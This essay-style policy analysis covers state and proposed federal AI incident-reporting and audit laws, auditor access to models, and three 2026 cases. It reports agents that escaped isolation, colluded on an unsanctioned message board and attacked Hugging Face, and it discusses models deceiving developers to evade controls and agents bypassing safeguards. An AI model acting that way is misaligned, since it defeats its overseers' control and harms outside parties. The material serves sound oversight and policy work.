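An AI system that breaks into another company and injures nobody can go unreported in California, New York and Illinois because of how those states define a "critical safety incident". A loss of control or the theft of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only above the definition's very high limits. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

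The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, so any "loss of control" would count. The Act does not define the phrase, but agents escaping a test and attacking an outside company would probably qualify.

Even then, the public might learn little. Anyone can read a listed company's Form 8-K about a cyberattack, but developers report AI incidents confidentially to an agency, and New York and Illinois exempt the reports from their freedom of information laws. The public will get only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If a summary mentions four incidents, a customer choosing between two developers won't know whether one of them was responsible for all four.

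A detailed account of how a model escaped might help someone repeat the attack, which is a reason for some secrecy but does not justify hiding the developer's name and the date. The states could publish those at once and the method after the developer has fixed the weakness.

### What the auditors would check

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's transparency requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

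But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial. Illinois neither licenses the auditors nor inspects their work. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency also receive only the redacted copy, so they could struggle to tell whether the developer had removed too much.

The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act is similar but narrower, since it covers only compliance with the framework. For the largest developers, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough. The process would work like this:

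1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, which leaves the developer less room to negotiate the wording first.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it will do about any faults.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends its response to the department and publishes a redacted version of the report.

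If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then order the developer to restrict the model or stop using it.

The verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. That resembles the test for uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson*, but the numbers are much harder to estimate. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. The model passes if the odds of catastrophe are 1 in 1,000, because the expected cost is $5 billion, but it fails if they are 1 in 400, because the expected cost rises to $12.5 billion. Nobody can currently estimate such odds closely enough to tell these two cases apart, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

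The bill also shields verifiers from lawsuits when a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Accountants have no such shield under Section 11. Verifiers might refuse the work without some protection, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. Instead of lawsuits, the bill relies on the threat of losing the licence. The department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards and it had not given adequate warning. This will deter careless work only if the department has the staff to find such failures.

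### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a fuller system. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computers, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also come with a stated level of assurance, so that readers know how much weight each conclusion can bear:

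| Level | What an auditor could conclude | Feasible now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A particular system appears to have certain properties, if the company's information is right | Yes, as the best of current practice |
| 2 | The company's main safety claims hold up against non-public evidence, with less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | The conclusions cover the full range of systems and risks and rest on few untested assumptions | No |
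| 4 | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

An ordinary financial audit does not reach level 4 either, but financial auditors can ask a bank to confirm a balance. For many questions about an AI model, the developer holds all the evidence, so the higher levels need new technical methods.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. Financial accounts for 2025 remain a record of that year, but a developer may change a model the week after an audit. Each finding would therefore state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. Automated checks would cover the parts that change daily, while auditors would return for deeper reviews of matters that change more slowly, such as governance.

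They recommend disclosing all financial ties, using standard contracts that prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and requiring waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having developers pay their auditors. A levy on all developers, with auditors assigned by lot, would be the obvious candidate given the results of the Gujarat audit experiment. New York and Illinois already charge large developers a share of the cost of running their AI laws, so a state could add auditors' fees to that charge.

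The proposal also includes a non-profit inspector of auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation. To avoid the PCAOB's recent troubles, the inspector would need a protected budget and should publish how it selects audits.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models or insure against AI risks, and could gain business from the system it proposes. That is no reason to dismiss the proposal, since few others have the experience to write it. Carter's accountants had a similar interest when they told the Senate in 1933 that their profession should do the audits.

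### How much access an auditor needs

Developers resist giving auditors deep access to their models, so it would help to know what auditors could do without it. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks, which they call probes, to carry out three audits. They varied the probe's access to the model, the number of queries it could use, and its size, which served as a measure of computation. Access began with the model's final answer and extended inward one layer at a time.

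| Audit | Models tested | What mattered most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computation |
| Detect when a developer passes off the response to one input as the response to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the inner layers |
| Detect lies by a language model | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one inner layer; queries and computation helped modestly |

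The resources can partly replace one another, but how much of one makes up for another depends on the question. For example, an auditor can test whether a lender's model treats men and women differently without seeing inside the model, by submitting test applications. Suppose the true approval rates are 60 per cent and 50 per cent. With 100 applications from each group, the standard error of the measured gap is 7 percentage points, so a measured gap of 10 points could easily be partly chance. With 10,000 from each group, the standard error falls to 0.7 points.

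But if the lender recognises the test applications and sends them to a fairer model, submitting more of them won't reveal the substitution. The auditor then needs to see which model produced the answers and how.

Giving lie-detection probes access to more of a model's layers did not always help them detect kinds of lies absent from their training data, but using more computation did. A law that simply required the deepest possible access could therefore expose a developer's secrets without improving the audit.

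These results are more useful as a guide to method than as a source of figures for legislation. The small classifiers are far simpler than a frontier model, and the researchers knew the right answers and could train the probes on them. A real auditor rarely has thousands of labelled lies from the model under investigation. Goyal and colleagues also note that better methods might achieve more with the same resources. They did not test the value of documents or logs.

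### Three cases from 2026

The only outside investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face shows how little access developers can currently give investigators. Three researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

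METR still reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. But without the model, the researchers could not rerun the events under different conditions to test their explanation of the agents' behavior. Because OpenAI controlled the redactions, readers also cannot be sure what a missing fact would have shown. Brundage and colleagues had warned in January that developers can use private contracts to shape the timing, scope and publication of such work.

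In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but it attributed the low risk more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

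An audit against Anthropic's own framework might have missed this, because Anthropic could have followed every step in its plan and still had weak evidence for its conclusion. The review is therefore evidence for the part of the FRONTIER Act under which verifiers judge whether safeguards are adequate, even though the Act's test of benefits against risks is hard to apply. The review also shows that redactions can change a reader's view of the evidence.

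California took a third route in November by suing OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. In a lawsuit, the state can demand internal documents and question staff under oath, as Pecora did with the bankers. If the case reaches that stage, it may reveal more than METR was allowed to publish, but it could take years and would cover only this incident.

### What the laws borrow and what they lack

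Many of the mechanisms in these laws come from securities regulation. Developers make periodic reports, report sudden events within days and publish their plans. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers list any "material weakness", as auditors do when they review a company's internal controls. New York has put its AI office inside its financial regulator.

The state laws also handle false statements better than Rule 10b-5 does. A developer in New York or Illinois may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, whether or not it meant to deceive. It has a defence, much like the diligence defence under Section 11, if it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. If an AI agent invented a figure and nobody checked it, the developer would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable. The FRONTIER Act would mostly replace this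 rule with a weaker one, under which the attorney general must prove that the developer knew its model report was inaccurate.

Four parts are missing or weak, the first being settled standards. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase that decades of published rules have given a definite meaning in accounting. No such rules exist for auditing the safety of a frontier model. The US standards agency NIST has published a voluntary guide to managing AI risk, and companies can be certified under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for how they manage AI. Both deal with procedures and set no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The European committees writing standards for high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act have repeatedly missed their deadlines.

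Record-keeping duties are also limited. State laws require developers to keep the unredacted versions of what they publish, and the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to keep each assessment and its supporting material for at least five years. The EU requires documentation of how a developer built and tested its model. None of these laws imposes a general duty to keep accurate records, like the one in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, that would cover what the organisation's systems did. An auditor may therefore find that a developer did not keep the logs needed to determine how often its internal agents bypassed a safeguard in a given period.

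No public body inspects the auditors. The proposed FRONTIER Act comes closest to establishing such inspections, because it would let the Commerce Department order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry. Under the bill and in Illinois, however, a developer may restrict note-taking and copying during the yearly audit, so an inspector might later find almost no record of what the auditor checked.

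People harmed by a model cannot sue its developer for breaking any of these disclosure rules, but they can still sue under older laws on negligence or defective products. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and lets courts order a company to hand over evidence. Under the directive, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss such as a wrongly refused loan.

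### Objections from developers

Developers say that deep audits would endanger their trade secrets and could help someone steal a model. The risk is real. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used even ordinary access to models to extract training data and copy a model's abilities. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under strict terms. The most sensitive work could take place on the developer's premises, with only part of the audit team present. These safeguards address concerns about audits better than concerns about publication, and outsiders still struggle to check whether redactions are justified. For assessments of the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act sensibly requires the department to review a redaction within 30 days if an attorney general thinks it is too broad.

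Another objection is that compelled disclosure violates developers' freedom of speech. American courts usually allow the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own products or services. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made online services write reports on how their products might harm children. It then blocked part of another that made social media companies explain how they defined hate speech and other disputed categories. Both laws required companies to express opinions on contested subjects. Requiring a safety framework has a similar weakness, since the developer must explain how it judges catastrophic risk. In December 2025, xAI challenged, partly on free-speech grounds, a third California law that requires developers to summarise their training data.

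As with conflict minerals, asking for facts, such as the date of an incident and what happened, is safer than asking for a judgement. Reports that go only to an agency may also raise fewer problems than public statements, although the law on children's services failed even though its reports went to the government. States may therefore have to choose between asking for fuller explanations and having a law that survives in court.

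Regulators can standardise how developers report simple facts before there is a reliable test of dangerous abilities. They could define what counts as an incident, or how to measure the share of internal agent activity that a developer monitors, and require every company to use the same definition. Some researchers and companies argue that it is too early for detailed standards, because tests of dangerous abilities go out of date within months and developers would train their models to pass any test named in law. But reporting these simpler facts doesn't depend on such tests. New York's AI office already has the power to add reporting requirements by regulation.

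Without such definitions, an audit may check a company only against its own plan. Suppose developer A promises to delay any model that solves 30 per cent of a set of problems about making pathogens, while developer B sets its limit at 80 per cent. Both have a model that solves 60 per cent. If A delays its model and B releases its own, both have followed their frameworks and get clean audits. If A releases its model, it can be fined for doing what B did lawfully. A careful lawyer would advise A to raise its limit, or to replace the number with a promise to "consider" the results. Auditing companies against their own plans is close to what George May's committee offered investors in 1932, when it let companies choose their own accounting methods.

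The arrangement still has some value. A developer that weakens its plan must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so journalists and rivals can compare the two versions. The audit also discourages a company from advertising one policy and following another. The arrangement seems a reasonable first step if common minimum limits follow, as the FRONTIER Act might allow. That bill would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the frameworks, but it lists only the topics the frameworks must cover and sets no limits itself.

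### Organisations that only use AI

None of these laws would make a lender disclose how its AI agents decide on loans, unless the lender also trained a frontier model. The developer's report might describe how the model performs in general, but not the lender's instructions, its data or how often its staff correct the results. The EU's separate duties for high-risk systems will apply to some of these organisations from December 2027.

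New York City already places an audit duty on users of AI tools. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that rely heavily on automated tools to choose job candidates to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The law uses a defined figure, the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

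In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because it applies only when a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The city relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law, but a rejected candidate rarely knows that software made the choice. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, according to a December 2025 report by New York's state comptroller.
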